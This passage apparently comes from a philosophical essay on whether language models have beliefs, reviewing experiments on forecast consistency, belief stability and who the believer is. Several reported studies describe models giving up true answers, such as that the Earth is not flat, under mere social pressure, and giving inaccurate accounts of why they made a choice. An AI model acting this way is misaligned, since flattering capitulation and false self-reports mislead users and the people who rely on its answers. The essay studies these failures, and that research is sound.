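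They fitted these equations to some of the cases and used them to predict answers in others. For each new case, they inferred *z* from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60–90% of the variation in the answers. The less capable models scored much lower, and their decisions followed *z* only loosely. The strongest models came close to switching from no to yes at a fixed value of *z*.

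Smolin and Wilder's predictions about the most capable models stayed accurate even for a type of instruction and a subject they had left out of the fitting. Someone could learn how such a model handles thresholds and costs in medicine and Werewolf, then predict its bets on social science. For the best models, asking only for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of using all the other answers.

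Weaker models also often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to say yes under an equivalent threshold. Such a model might call an event 60% likely and still turn down a bet on it at two to one. Smolin and Wilder suggest that its answers can still reflect a single degree of belief that the model converts inconsistently into words and decisions. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models.

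Schwitzgebel's second and fourth conditions require a model to use what it believes* when other questions depend on it. The strongest models of 2026 did so across 13 decisions, which is good evidence against extending his verdict to them, at least for forecasts.

### Would two numbers predict better?

Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each model two hidden numbers per case:

log-odds of yes = α + β₁ × log-odds of *z*₁ + β₂ × log-odds of *z*₂

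The second number could make a yes answer more or less likely, by an amount that differed for each prompt. Across all nine models and all three domains, predictions using two numbers were no better than those using one.

If the models' beliefs were fragmented, the second number should have helped. Suppose a model had one fragment for estimating how likely disease was and another for placing bets, and the two disagreed about many patients. One number couldn't describe both fragments, but *z*₁ could represent the estimate in one and *z*₂ the estimate in the other. The crime witness would need two numbers for the same reason. The result held for the weaker models too, so their erratic answers look more like noise than like two consistent sets of beliefs that conflict.

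This test would miss some divisions. Because each prompt has its own α, a steady difference between prompts doesn't require a second number. If Juliet taught only black students and marked all of them a little lower than her stated opinions implied, a higher threshold for good marks would account for her bias. With a mixed class, her marks would depend on race in a way that her stated opinions didn't, and the second number could capture that difference. A model divided about only a few patients would also have little effect on the average score.

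A more serious limit is that the model was making forecasts from case details in the prompt. It had to weigh a patient's age, blood pressure and so on, but it didn't have to recall anything about that patient. GPT-4 had trouble reversing facts it remembered from training, but not statements in its prompt. A model could therefore have one steady opinion about every patient in the study and still fail to recall a fact from its training when asked about it in reverse. The prompts also told the model to reason before answering, so it could have worked out a similar estimate each time. The results don't show whether it had that estimate stored beforehand.

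### When the model thinks the case through again

Smolin and Wilder tested how much the reasoning itself affects the estimate. They took 30 cases from each domain and had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate passages of reasoning about each one. They didn't tell the models to settle on a number in these passages. After each passage, they asked for a probability five times, which gave 30 × 5 × 5 = 750 answers per model in each domain. They then calculated

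share due to reasoning = variation between passages ÷ total variation for the same case

Typically, about half of the variation in a model's answers about one Werewolf player came from which line of reasoning the model happened to write.

In a larger version of the experiment, the models wrote 20 passages per case and answered all 16 prompts after each one. Answers given after the same passage generally predicted each other better, and sometimes much better, than they predicted answers given after a different passage. But answers given after different passages usually still predicted each other to some extent, so the models weren't forming their estimates entirely anew each time.

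On a strict reading, this counts against the fifth condition, because the estimate changed without new evidence about the player. But the condition requires only that tendencies be "relatively stable", and people's estimates also change when they think again, as they did in Vul and Pashler's study. Both models in the branching experiment were also much weaker than the strongest model in the same study.

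The variation also doesn't fit an access table well. The prompt and the task were the same each time, and the answers differed because of the reasoning the model wrote before answering. Nobody could have given each line of reasoning its own row in advance, as they could have for questions that give a name and questions that give a flat number.

### Beliefs* under pressure

The fifth condition lets a belief* change in response to new evidence, so a fair test has to distinguish evidence from mere pressure. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, began with 995 questions that the open model Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading material to the prompt, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. For example, it had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it switched to Jacob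 Palis when told that other AI agents agreed on Palis.

A person might do the same if several colleagues gave Palis as the answer, and might be right to, because agreement among informed people is evidence. Other prompts in the study contained only true statements about the wrong person. These gave the model no reason to change its answer, but they also lowered its accuracy, particularly for facts about which it had learned little else.

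Xu and colleagues measured this surrounding knowledge by asking about eight related facts on average for each question:

score = share of right answers to the question × geometric mean of the shares for the related facts

If a model always gets the main question right, and gets three related questions right 100%, 80% and 50% of the time, its score is 1 × (1 × 0.8 × 0.5)^(1/3), or about 0.74. Under pressure from other agents, Qwen3 lost 17.6% of its accuracy on the 35% of facts with the highest scores and 28.8% on the 35% with the lowest. The other three models showed the same pattern.

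These losses are far smaller than the one in the first experiment, so 33.8% is not a general measure of how fragile the model's answers are. When Xu and colleagues asked Qwen3 to reconsider its answers, the loss on low-scoring facts shrank from 28.8% to 16.0%, so the model could evidently still use many of the facts it had just got wrong.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, looked for a similar kind of support in the internal states of 12 open models released between February 2024 and March 2025. In their example, a model finds "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally probable, but it also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo is then less secure, because the model hasn't ruled out something incompatible with it. They define the stability of a belief P as follows, where *x* is any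 other statement in the same subject area that the model doesn't disbelieve:

stability of P = number of statements *x* that leave P above the threshold for belief ÷ number of statements *x*

A belief that stays above the threshold given 88 out of 100 other statements has a stability of 0.88. The typical average stability was 0.88 for beliefs about where cities are, 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. The probability of a belief on its own explained less than half of the variation in its stability.

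Dies and her co-authors then paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stabilities, and had a user disagree with each one three times. The model's confidence in the less stable belief moved more, on average, in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The effect was clearly distinguishable from zero in only 11 of them, and in one it clearly went the other way. Their measure counts both rises and falls in confidence, so it doesn't show how often a model changed its answer. But along with the results from Xu and colleagues, this experiment suggests that a model's belief* depends partly on what else the model believes*, as one would expect from the third and fourth conditions.

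Dies and colleagues found no consistent link between a model's size and its stability. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions for which every option was correct, so that a model couldn't seem inconsistent just because it was bad at the task. They found that size alone didn't make beliefs more consistent as a text went on, but further training on code and mathematics did. This is compatible with the trend Smolin and Wilder found, because they ranked models by overall capability, which depends on training as well as size.

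### Talking a model out of arithmetic

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to make models give up five basic truths, including that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth isn't flat and that Barcelona isn't the capital of Spain. The pressure they used included no evidence about these facts. In some messages the user asked the model to prove its trust by agreeing, and in others the user argued that the model couldn't know anything because it only repeated patterns from its training data. All eight models they tested in autumn 2025 gave in.

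The study's several versions describe the newer models differently. In a supplement to an earlier version, Sokol and colleagues report that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted social pressure on all five topics. GPT-5.2 gave way on the Moon landings only after the researchers had assigned it a "friendly" personality. In the same supplement, Gemini 3 Pro agrees that evolution is false, then takes it back a turn later. But an early version of the main paper lists Gemini 3 Pro among the models that resisted social pressure entirely.

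In the October 2026 version, Sokol and colleagues report that every model gave way on at least one path. Models that had resisted the personal appeals gave in to sceptical arguments or to criticism of the way they were arguing. The conclusions are also the most cautious of any version. Sokol and colleagues drop an earlier claim that the order of the arguments makes no difference, and they acknowledge that the experiment doesn't measure how often models give way. One failure in five conversations counted against a model, as did suspending judgement. The study had no human participants for comparison.

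Schwitzgebel's third condition includes the word "rarely", so one failure in five determined attempts doesn't rule out a belief*. Some of the failures are also familiar from philosophy classes. Under its friendly personality, GPT-5.2 wrote that it couldn't verify its own training without relying on that training, and that it would put the probability of the Moon landings at 50% if it had to give a number. Egan's student makes an equally strange concession, giving up belief in causation in the seminar room but relying on it when playing billiards. We would learn more about GPT-5.2 by asking it, later in the same conversation, to plan a museum exhibition about the 1960s. If it included the landings as usual, the 50% would be a view it held only while discussing scepticism.

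The older models' failures do more damage to the case for treating their answers as beliefs. A model that says the Earth is flat because a user asked it to be vulnerable has changed its answer without evidence or argument. It may only have been playing along, like the man who talked about a gold tooth to keep the conversation moving, and the October version allows that a model that goes on to describe a flat Earth may be reasoning from a supposition. Either way, what the model said in that conversation is a poor guide to what it would say in the next.

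### Do models act on what they say?

Juliet would pass any test of whether her statements are consistent, since she always argues for equality. Her belief is in-between because her conduct doesn't match what she says. A model could likewise give consistent answers but make decisions that conflict with them.

One way to test whether a model's answers and actions are stable enough to count as beliefs is to ask it how likely an event is and then offer it a bet. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025), Pal and colleagues tested whether models would bet in the direction of their stated beliefs, and concluded that models' confidence doesn't align with their actions. A model that calls an event likely and then bets against it resembles Juliet, whose marks conflict with her opinion. But a model that only turns down a favourable bet may be less like her, since Smolin and Wilder point out that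 risk aversion could explain the refusal. Risk aversion wouldn't explain why Juliet is surprised by clever black students but not by clever white ones. In Smolin and Wilder's study, the strongest models treated bets almost exactly like equivalent decisions that involved no betting.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised a test that works without knowing what a model wants. They ask for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another. If the stated probability includes everything the model is using to judge whether a patient is ill, then among patients with the same stated probability, the decision should tell an observer nothing more about who is actually ill. In symbols, with *a* for the action, θ for the patient's true condition and *P* for the stated probability:

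*a* ⊥ θ | *P*

Suppose a model estimates a 30% chance of illness for each of 200 patients and recommends treatment for 100 of them. If 30% of the patients in both groups turn out to be ill, its decisions contain no information beyond its estimates. If 40% of those it would treat are ill but only 20% of the others are, its decisions used information that its estimates left out. Yamin and colleagues also require the chance of each decision to shift systematically as the stated probability rises, because a model that reported random probabilities and made random decisions would also show no difference between the groups.

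They applied these tests to diagnosis in four medical settings. The models' decisions revealed information that their stated probabilities left out, but the gap was small for the strongest models. Juliet's marking also reveals something missing from her stated opinion, but that is a bias that makes her marks less accurate, whereas the information the models left out helped them tell who was ill. The models are more like a doctor with a good instinct that she can't put into figures than like someone whose conduct conflicts with her convictions.

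Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared models' decisions with their explanations. They had four small or medium-sized models choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four qualities. Each model also named the quality that had mattered most. From 400 practice problems in each area, the researchers estimated how much weight a model gave to each quality *f*:

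log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + the sum, over the four qualities, of β*f* × (A's level − B's level)

Suppose the weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 0.5 for safety and 0.4 for durability. Drug A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, while drug B is two levels better on durability. Efficacy then adds 1.5 in favour of A, safety adds 1.0 and durability subtracts 0.8, so the formula predicts that the model will choose A, mainly because of efficacy. If the model chooses A but names safety as the main reason, its explanation is wrong.

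On new problems, the formula predicted 80.4% of the choices, but the quality it picked out matched the one the model named only about 61% of the time. Part of the gap comes from the scoring method. When the formula predicts the wrong option, it picks out a quality that favors that option, so a model that explains its actual choice can't match it. If none of those cases matched, the match rate among correctly predicted choices would be about 76%. The models also almost never named an irrelevant quality, such as the symmetry of the packaging, when the researchers included one, so their explanations weren't arbitrary.

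Juliet can make the same mistake. She may think she gave an essay a low mark for its argument when the real reason was the student's race. But being wrong about one's reasons doesn't by itself make a belief in-between. A model that chose drug A for its efficacy but gave safety as its reason was wrong about itself, yet it may have had settled views about how effective and how safe the drug was. Freedman and Toni call the combination of predictable choices and unreliable explanations a weak form of superficial belief, limited to the decision in question.

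In the experiments by Smolin and Wilder and by Freedman and Toni, the models' "actions" were choices written in reply to a prompt, and nothing happened as a result. Schwitzgebel expects talk of belief to become practically unavoidable with robots that share our surroundings. His example is a nursing robot that goes to the drawer where it last left the pills, tells people that they are there, and asks whether somebody has moved them if the drawer is empty. The hardware shop could run a similar test by letting its assistant choose the glue for a real lunchbox repair. If the assistant picked Alder, its yes would be guiding its actions as well as its words. If it reliably avoided Alder, it would be the reverse of Juliet, giving the wrong answer when asked but acting on the right one.

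## Does the belief belong to the model, the conversation or the character it plays?

Lewis's beliefs about Princeton were fragmented because they all belonged to one person. If he had thought that Nassau Street ran east-west and a colleague had thought that it ran north-south, they would simply have disagreed, and nobody would have needed fragments to explain it. With a language model, it is less obvious that there is only one believer. When the glue assistant approved Alder in one conversation and listed it as dangerous in another, there may have been two believers who disagreed, or no believer at all.

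The television series *Severance* raises the same problem about people. An operation has separated its office workers' memories of work from their memories of home. If a worker said at the office that Alder was safe and at home that it wasn't, we could describe him as one man with fragmented beliefs or as two people sharing a body. The philosopher David Chalmers uses the series in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025) to ask what counts as one speaker when the speaker is an AI. He is sympathetic to the view that identity over time depends on memory and other psychological connections, which favours counting the worker as two people.

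### Quasi-beliefs

Chalmers first sets aside whether language models have real beliefs. According to interpretivism, a system believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. Most philosophers think this isn't enough, so Chalmers uses the same test to define something weaker. A system has a quasi-belief that P if we can interpret its behaviour, by a suitable method, as that of a system that believes P. He leaves open whether a quasi-belief is also a belief, and he admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the shape of the flat.

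Chalmers argues that a core of consistency is enough to interpret a model in this way, even if its behaviour is otherwise unstable. A model can have many quasi-beliefs on subjects where it is consistent, and lack them where it isn't.

Congdon (2025) objects in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that the instability extends beyond a few subjects. Telling a model to act as a villain reverses its quasi-beliefs at once. Congdon thinks a state that one prompt can reverse is a prediction about what fits the context, not a psychological state.

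Results in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) help to assess this objection. With no earlier conversation, Google's Gemma 3 answered 99.0% of yes-or-no questions about general facts correctly. After a short exchange announcing that it was "opposite day", the model got 11.8% right. Random guessing would have got about half right, so the model must have been using the correct answers to produce the wrong ones. A person playing the same game would also score badly without changing any beliefs.

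The researchers also gave Gemma a conversation in which an AI talks about chakras, supposed centres of spiritual energy in the body, and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma still answered 95.0% of the general questions correctly, but its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to zero. So its answers had a consistent core that did not include chakras. We can apply Chalmers's reply only once we know whose consistency to measure. If the believer is the model, the reply implies that it has no settled quasi-belief about chakras, but if the believer is the conversation, it may have a definite, false one.

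### The trained model

A trained model is a large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for calculating with them. Chalmers gives three reasons for denying that we talk to the model itself, as Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report in *Where is the Mind?*. The model is an abstract object that need not be running anywhere, and it doesn't change during a conversation. It also behaves so differently in different conversations that no coherent description fits all of them.

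Goldstein and Lederman's *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), which Beckmann and Butlin discuss, starts from interpretationism and reaches a similar conclusion. They look for the entity whose behaviour we can predict best by attributing to it a fairly simple and coherent set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. They think this entity is the instance of the model running in a particular conversation. Such an instance tends to act as if it wanted to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to pursue any further goals in its prompt.

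Their warning against dividing too finely resembles Elga and Rayo's rule for access tables, and it complicates the glue example. If the assistant gives the same two answers in thousands of conversations, one table for the model predicts them all, while treating each conversation as a new believer would require thousands of nearly identical descriptions. An interpretationist therefore has some reason to attribute information about Alder to the model, even if the model as a whole is too erratic to have beliefs about everything.

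The belief is less likely to belong to the computers that run the model, because servers in New York, Texas and California may handle successive messages in one conversation, and a single chip may work on many conversations at once.

### The conversation

Chalmers concludes that the speaker is tied to the conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which runs on hardware around the world but is a single cart to the customer. A virtual instance is the model as it runs on one conversation, whatever the hardware. Chalmers prefers what he calls a thread, a series of steps that each take over the conversation history from the step before. A thread continues even if the company switches to a different model halfway through.

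Beckmann and Butlin think that switching models replaces one mind with another. As a model processes each token, it stores results that it uses in later calculations. In an experiment they cite, Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before it wrote the first word, its internal state already represented "rabbit", and the stored results carried this plan to the end of the line. If a different model took over after the words "His hunger", it would receive the text without the plan and might end the line with "habit".

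This disagreement would matter to the hardware shop if its software sent short questions to a cheap model and longer ones to a better model. An employee could ask both glue questions in what looked like one conversation and get each answer from a different model. On Chalmers's view, one speaker would have contradicted itself, whereas on Beckmann and Butlin's view, two speakers would have disagreed.

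The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects both views. He argues that only the transcript and the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, which is too little for a lasting speaker, so the speaker we seem to meet is an illusion. The rhyme is good evidence that more than the transcript carries over between steps, but weaker evidence that a believer persists, since a system can pass on information without believing it.

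### The character

Anthropic has proposed that a language model simulates a character called the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the AI behaves. Perhaps the beliefs belong to this character. A character could be steadier than a conversation, which can begin with a helpful assistant and end with something quite different.

Chalmers has received hundreds of emails from people who, after long conversations with a chatbot, regard it as a colleague and often believe that a new conscious being has emerged. He calls this being "Aura". Lu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal state moved steadily away from its usual Assistant state during a conversation of this kind. When they limited this shift, the Aura-like behaviour disappeared.

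Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment on what sustains such a character. They gave the model Qwen 3 32B an Aura conversation and asked it ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then shifted the stored results from its earlier replies towards the Assistant, leaving the text unchanged, and it called itself a "language model" all ten times. They describe this as preliminary, but it suggests that a character depends partly on what the model has stored about its earlier replies.

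They take two views about characters seriously. On the first, a believer is one stretch of a conversation in which the model keeps the same character, so a change of character creates a new believer. On the second, all the conversations in which a model adopts the same character belong to one believer. If someone lost an account and later coaxed the same model into being Aura again, this would be a new Aura on the first view and the old one on the second.

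The second view allows one believer to contradict itself across conversations. Beckmann and Butlin imagine two users who tell Aura incompatible things about a recent event, so that it believes P in one conversation and not-P in the other. They don't find this very troubling, because the two branches have had different experiences, and a person can also believe different things at different times. This explanation doesn't fit the glue assistant, because nobody told it anything about Alder in either conversation and it was the same helpful shop assistant in both. If that character is a single believer, its contradiction looks much more like the crime witness's than like a change of mind.

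### Role-play

Murray Shanahan, a researcher at Imperial College London and Google DeepMind, warned in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that words such as "knows" and "believes" make these systems seem more human than they are. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. People can then keep using ordinary words about the mind without attributing to the model human characteristics it lacks. In a more complicated version of this view, the model maintains many possible characters at once instead of committing to one.

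Fiction illustrates what this would mean for the glue assistant. Dr Watson has a war wound in his shoulder in one Sherlock Holmes story and in his leg in another. The text is inconsistent, and there is nobody whose beliefs could explain it, so readers don't conclude that Watson has fragmented beliefs about his body or that he lied in one of the stories. The comparison is imperfect because Watson's author could have checked the earlier story, whereas role-play leaves open whether anything behind the assistant's character has the correct facts.

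The strongest evidence for role-play comes from another experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, who include Shanahan. They gave Gemma a script in which two AIs argue about whether they are conscious, and measured which answers its internal state represented as factual. These answers flipped depending on whose turn it was. Conversations written by other models had about as much effect as Gemma's own, while clearly fictional stories had much less. The researchers think Gemma was adapting to a role rather than changing its beliefs. This seems right for the scripted argument, since something that reverses with every turn hardly counts as a belief.

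Role-play often barely changes how a model internally represents the truth of statements. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Charles Darwin and tested it on false statements those figures would have accepted, including that light travels through a substance called aether. They scored the model's internal representations on a scale where its average false statement is 0 and its average true one is 1. Training the model on 300 answers in character raised the false statements' score by only 0.05. When challenged, the model defended these statements just 14.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for true statements the character would also have accepted. It often withdrew the false claim while staying in character.

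More intensive character training raised the score by 0.124, and the model then defended the false statements 62.3% of the time when challenged. So there seems to be no sharp line between playing someone who holds a belief and coming to treat the belief as true. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may detect how plausible a statement is instead of whether the model believes it, but the model's responses to the challenges support the same conclusion.

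The two studies used different models and subjects, which may be why Gemma's marks flipped while Llama's barely moved. Gemma's role also came from a conversation in which it seemed to have made the claims already. Still, the Llama results are hard to explain if there is only the role, because something in the model kept separating true statements from false ones while the character said otherwise.

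### How much an answer from another conversation can show

The choice of believer changes what the glue assistant's contradiction amounts to.

| Who has the belief | The two answers come in separate conversations | The two answers come in one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | One believer contradicts itself | One believer contradicts itself |
| The conversation | Two believers disagree | One believer contradicts itself or changes its mind |
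| The character, within one conversation | Two believers disagree | One believer contradicts itself or changes its mind, unless the character changes |
| The character, wherever the model adopts it | One believer contradicts itself | One believer contradicts itself or changes its mind, unless the character changes |
| Nobody | The text is inconsistent | The text is inconsistent |

If belief belongs to the conversation, then the list of dangerous glues came from a different speaker and is at most indirect evidence of what the first speaker believed. The shop is like a manager who hears one employee approve Alder and another warn against it. The warning doesn't show that the first employee knew better, but if both took the same safety course, the first is more likely to have learned about Alder too.

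Two conversations with the same model have far more in common than two employees who took the same course. Both start from the same weights, and if the shop gives both the same instructions, they are identical until the employee types her question. Any fact stored in the weights during training is present in both. The evidence from the list is strong if the assistant learned about Alder in training and lists it in nearly every fresh conversation.

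Evidence from a second conversation is weak if the information came from that conversation. Suppose the shop's software looks up the maker's data sheets when someone asks for a list, but not when someone asks about a single glue. Then the speaker that said yes never had the information, and its answer was an ordinary mistake. Such evidence is also weak if the first conversation has already changed how the model treats the subject. Gemma's good answers about chakras in a fresh conversation would be a poor guide to what it took to be true at the end of the conversation about them.

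The shop can replay the first conversation up to just before the assistant said yes and ask for the list instead, which it couldn't do with a human employee. Beckmann and Butlin note that running the same text through the same model recreates almost exactly the same internal states. In the glue example there were no earlier messages to replay, so asking for the list in any new conversation is the same test. If new conversations reliably list Alder as dangerous, the conversation that approved it would almost certainly have done so too if the employee had asked for the list first.

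Counting the two conversations as separate believers doesn't remove the puzzle. Each started with a tendency to give either answer, depending on which question the employee asked. But replaying a conversation with a different question shows only how the speaker would have answered that question. Lampinen and colleagues warn that asking a question may change the model's internal state, so the information behind the list may not have been active when the assistant said yes.

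## If one part of a system holds the truth, does the system know it?

The assistant that approved Alder would have listed it as dangerous if the employee had asked for a list. Suppose this makes the assistant a single speaker with the right information in one part, and that such a speaker can have beliefs. It still isn't clear that the speaker believed or knew that Alder was unsafe. If one clerk in an insurance company has opened a letter about a fire, we may hesitate to say that the company knows about the fire, especially if the clerk never passes such letters on. We need a principle for deciding when information in one part counts as something the whole believes or knows. Philosophers have proposed several, and they lead to different conclusions about the assistant.

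### Believing whatever any part believes

The simplest principle is that a person believes P if any one of her belief states implies P. Elga and Rayo point out that Stalnaker relied on it in *Inquiry* when he argued that one person could have several belief states at once. Lewis used much the same rule for his beliefs about Princeton, where one fragment was enough for him to believe something.

This principle would complete the argument against the assistant. One row of its access table contains the information that Alder must not touch food, so the assistant believed this all along, even when it approved Alder. But if the other row contains the information that Alder is safe, the assistant believed that all along too. It then contradicted one belief by approving Alder and the other by listing Alder as dangerous. The correct answer would therefore be as much a knowing falsehood as the wrong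 one.

The principle has the same effect on people. Lewis thought Nassau Street ran east-west when he was on it and north-south when he was near the railway. By that principle, he would have said something he believed to be false every time he told a visitor which way it ran, but he was only confused.

We could make the principle more cautious by adding that no other part may believe the opposite. This clears Lewis, and it clears the assistant if it has false information about Alder when someone asks directly. But the assistant may have no information about Alder at that point and say yes by default. Then no part of it believes that Alder is safe, so the cautious version implies that it believed its own answer was false. This is an odd result, because the assistant would be cleared if it had been misinformed but not if it merely drew a blank, as Jack does when someone asks who lives in 23-H.

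### Lewis's rule for knowledge

A principle of this kind seems to work better for knowledge, because nobody can know something false. If one part of the assistant knows that Alder is unsafe, no other part can know that it is safe. Lewis tentatively proposed the principle for knowledge in 1996, while defending a theory of knowledge. On his theory, a person knows P if her evidence rules out every possibility in which P is false, except those we are right to ignore. The theory is supposed to explain why arguments for scepticism are so persuasive. Once people wonder whether they are brains in vats, with a computer producing all their experiences, they are no longer ignoring that possibility. Their evidence can't rule it out, so they no longer know that they have hands.

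Lewis then imagined two philosophers who discuss such possibilities while walking in the bush. The part of each philosopher that talks no longer knows where they are, but the part that finds the way still does. Lewis thought it was awkward to ask what the whole person knows. He suggested that, if we need an answer, we should say that a person knows whatever any one of her compartments knows. By that rule, the philosophers know where they are, as they plainly do.

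Spectre (2018), in *Compartmentalized Knowledge*, argues that this rule undermines the theory Lewis was defending. The compartment that finds the way knows that the philosophers are walking in the bush. A brain in a vat can't walk anywhere, and on Lewis's theory a compartment that knows something also knows whatever follows from it. So this compartment knows that the philosophers are not brains in vats. By Lewis's rule, the philosophers know it too, even while they are discussing the possibility. But his theory implies that they can't know it during that discussion.

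Saying that a system knows something only if every compartment knows it would avoid this problem. But then the philosophers wouldn't know where they were until they changed the subject, and Jack wouldn't know which flat Beatrice Ogden lives in, even though he can tell anyone who gives him her name.

Someone who doesn't think that attention destroys knowledge can keep Lewis's rule despite Spectre's objection. But the rule also gives doubtful results for patients who have had the main connection between the two halves of their brain cut. In a case that Elga and Rayo take from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, such a patient sees a picture of a chicken on his left and a picture of a shovel on his right. He says he sees a shovel, but when asked to hand over a toy like the thing he sees, he hands over a chicken. Suppose he had also denied seeing a chicken. Part of him had the right information, so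 on Lewis's rule he may well have known that his denial was false. It seems more natural to say that he didn't know, or that the question of whether he knew has no good answer.

The rule also assumes that a part can know something. The part of the assistant that produces the list contains accurate information about Alder, but so does the maker's data sheet, which doesn't know anything. If the part only contains information, the rule has no knowledge to extend to the whole assistant.

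### Enough of the typical dispositions

Elga and Rayo think that one row of a person's access table is too little for belief, and they doubt that any simple principle could connect the table with her beliefs. As a rough guide, they would ascribe a belief if and only if the table predicts enough of the dispositions that go with that belief.

How much the list shows depends on what else the assistant does. Suppose the shop gives it eight more tasks involving Alder, such as writing a warning label, choosing a glue for a lunchbox and checking a customer's repair plan. If it treats Alder as unsafe in all eight and answers wrongly only when an employee asks outright, we could reasonably say that it believes Alder is unsafe and that its yes contradicted that belief. If it treats Alder as safe in all eight, the list is the exception, and we should say that it believes Alder is safe.

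Many results would fall between these. Belief doesn't begin at a set number of tasks, and the tasks don't all count equally. Answering a direct question correctly is one of the most typical things a believer does, so failing at that counts more against belief than leaving Alder off a label.

We can't ascribe either belief to the assistant from the two answers alone. That doesn't mean it lacked both, because declining to ascribe a belief is different from denying it. Schwitzgebel would neither ascribe nor deny the belief in such a case. At least the assistant's correct answer doesn't count as a knowing falsehood under the guide, as it did under the simplest principle.

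### Belief relative to a question

Another way to avoid contradictory beliefs is to describe what the assistant believes relative to each question, rather than in general. Elga and Rayo consider saying that, relative to one question but not the other, Jack believes that the person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden. Likewise, the assistant would believe, relative to the list question, that Alder is unsafe and, relative to the direct question, that it is safe. The employee asked the direct question, so the assistant's "yes" matched what it believed relative to that question.

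People sometimes talk as if they hold a belief in one role but not in another. Someone might say that she believes in impartiality as a judge but not as a parent. Spectre notes that people rarely talk about knowledge this way. A woman who says "As a doctor, I know that this is serious" is claiming expertise, and doesn't mean that she stops knowing it when she gets home. Spectre also objects that if knowledge belongs to compartments, the compartments are like several people who each know different things, and we still can't say what the person as a whole knows.

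Relative belief is a clear way to report what is in an access table, but it excuses the assistant too easily. Suppose a shop worker learned on a safety course last week that Alder is unsafe, but she doesn't think of the course when a customer asks about Alder, and she says it is fine. Relative to that question, she didn't believe that Alder was unsafe, and she could use the same defence, but her manager could still tell her that she knew.

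### A stored record

Some representationalists could explain why the manager might be right. The course left a record in the worker's memory that was still there while she was serving the customer. If a stored record is enough for belief, even when the person can't retrieve it, then when she approved Alder, she believed it was unsafe.

On this principle, whether the assistant believed Alder was unsafe when it said yes depends on what the model contains. If training left a record that Alder is unsafe, the assistant believed it, however hard the record was to reach. But the assistant might have no such record and instead work out its list each time from general facts about solvents, and the transcripts could be identical in both cases.

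The principle also implies that systems have a great many beliefs. The probe that Gekhman and colleagues used sometimes picked out a right answer that the model hadn't produced in 1,000 attempts. Suppose the probe was detecting stored records. If a record is enough for belief, the model believed the right answer in all those cases and believed that each of its 1,000 wrong answers was false. It seems wrong to say this about a model that could not retrieve the fact.

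As Schwitzgebel explains, most representationalists count a stored representation as a belief only if it plays a certain role. It should be the kind of thing that perception or inference can produce, and it should tend to affect what the person says, does and concludes. A record can play only part of this role. If the assistant has a record about Alder, that record affects the list but not the direct answer. So representationalists who define belief by its role have in-between cases too, although Schwitzgebel thinks their talk of boxes and files makes these cases easy to overlook.

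### Knowledge without belief

The manager said the worker *knew*, and perhaps she could be right even if the worker didn't quite believe it. Most philosophers would disagree, because they think knowing something involves believing it. In 1966 the philosopher Colin Radford offered a counterexample. Jean is certain he doesn't know any English history, but when someone asks him for dates, he gets many right, including the death of Queen Elizabeth in 1603. He feels he is guessing, and his success surprises him. Radford thought Jean knew the date without believing it. David Armstrong replied that the case wasn't clear enough to test a theory of knowledge, and Radford answered that perhaps it was clear enough.

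In *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011) surveyed non-philosophers passing by on the University of Wisconsin at Madison campus. Each person read one of five stories and answered one question. For each story, 30 people said whether the main character knew something and 30 others said whether she or he believed it.

In their version of Radford's story, Kate has memorised the date of Elizabeth's death for an exam. When the teacher announces that one minute is left, she panics, decides she will have to guess, and writes "1603". In another story, Jamie has been watching a horror film in which aliens lay eggs in taps. When her friend goes to get a glass of water, Jamie, before she has had time to think, shouts at her to stop. Ben, the forgetful driver, also appears, as does a version of Juliet whose prejudice is against student athletes.

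| Story | Said the character knew | Said the character believed |
|---|---|---|
| Kate writes the right date but thinks she is guessing | 87% | 37% |
| Ben drives towards a bridge that he has read is closed | 67% | 50% |
| Juliet says that athletes are as capable as other students but treats them as less capable | 63% | 23% |
| Jamie shouts a warning about the tap | 83% | 30% |
| Tim explains away overwhelming evidence of his wife's affair | 87% | 67% |

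Overall, 77% ascribed knowledge and 41% ascribed belief. The gaps for Ben and Tim were small enough to be due to chance, but the other three were not.

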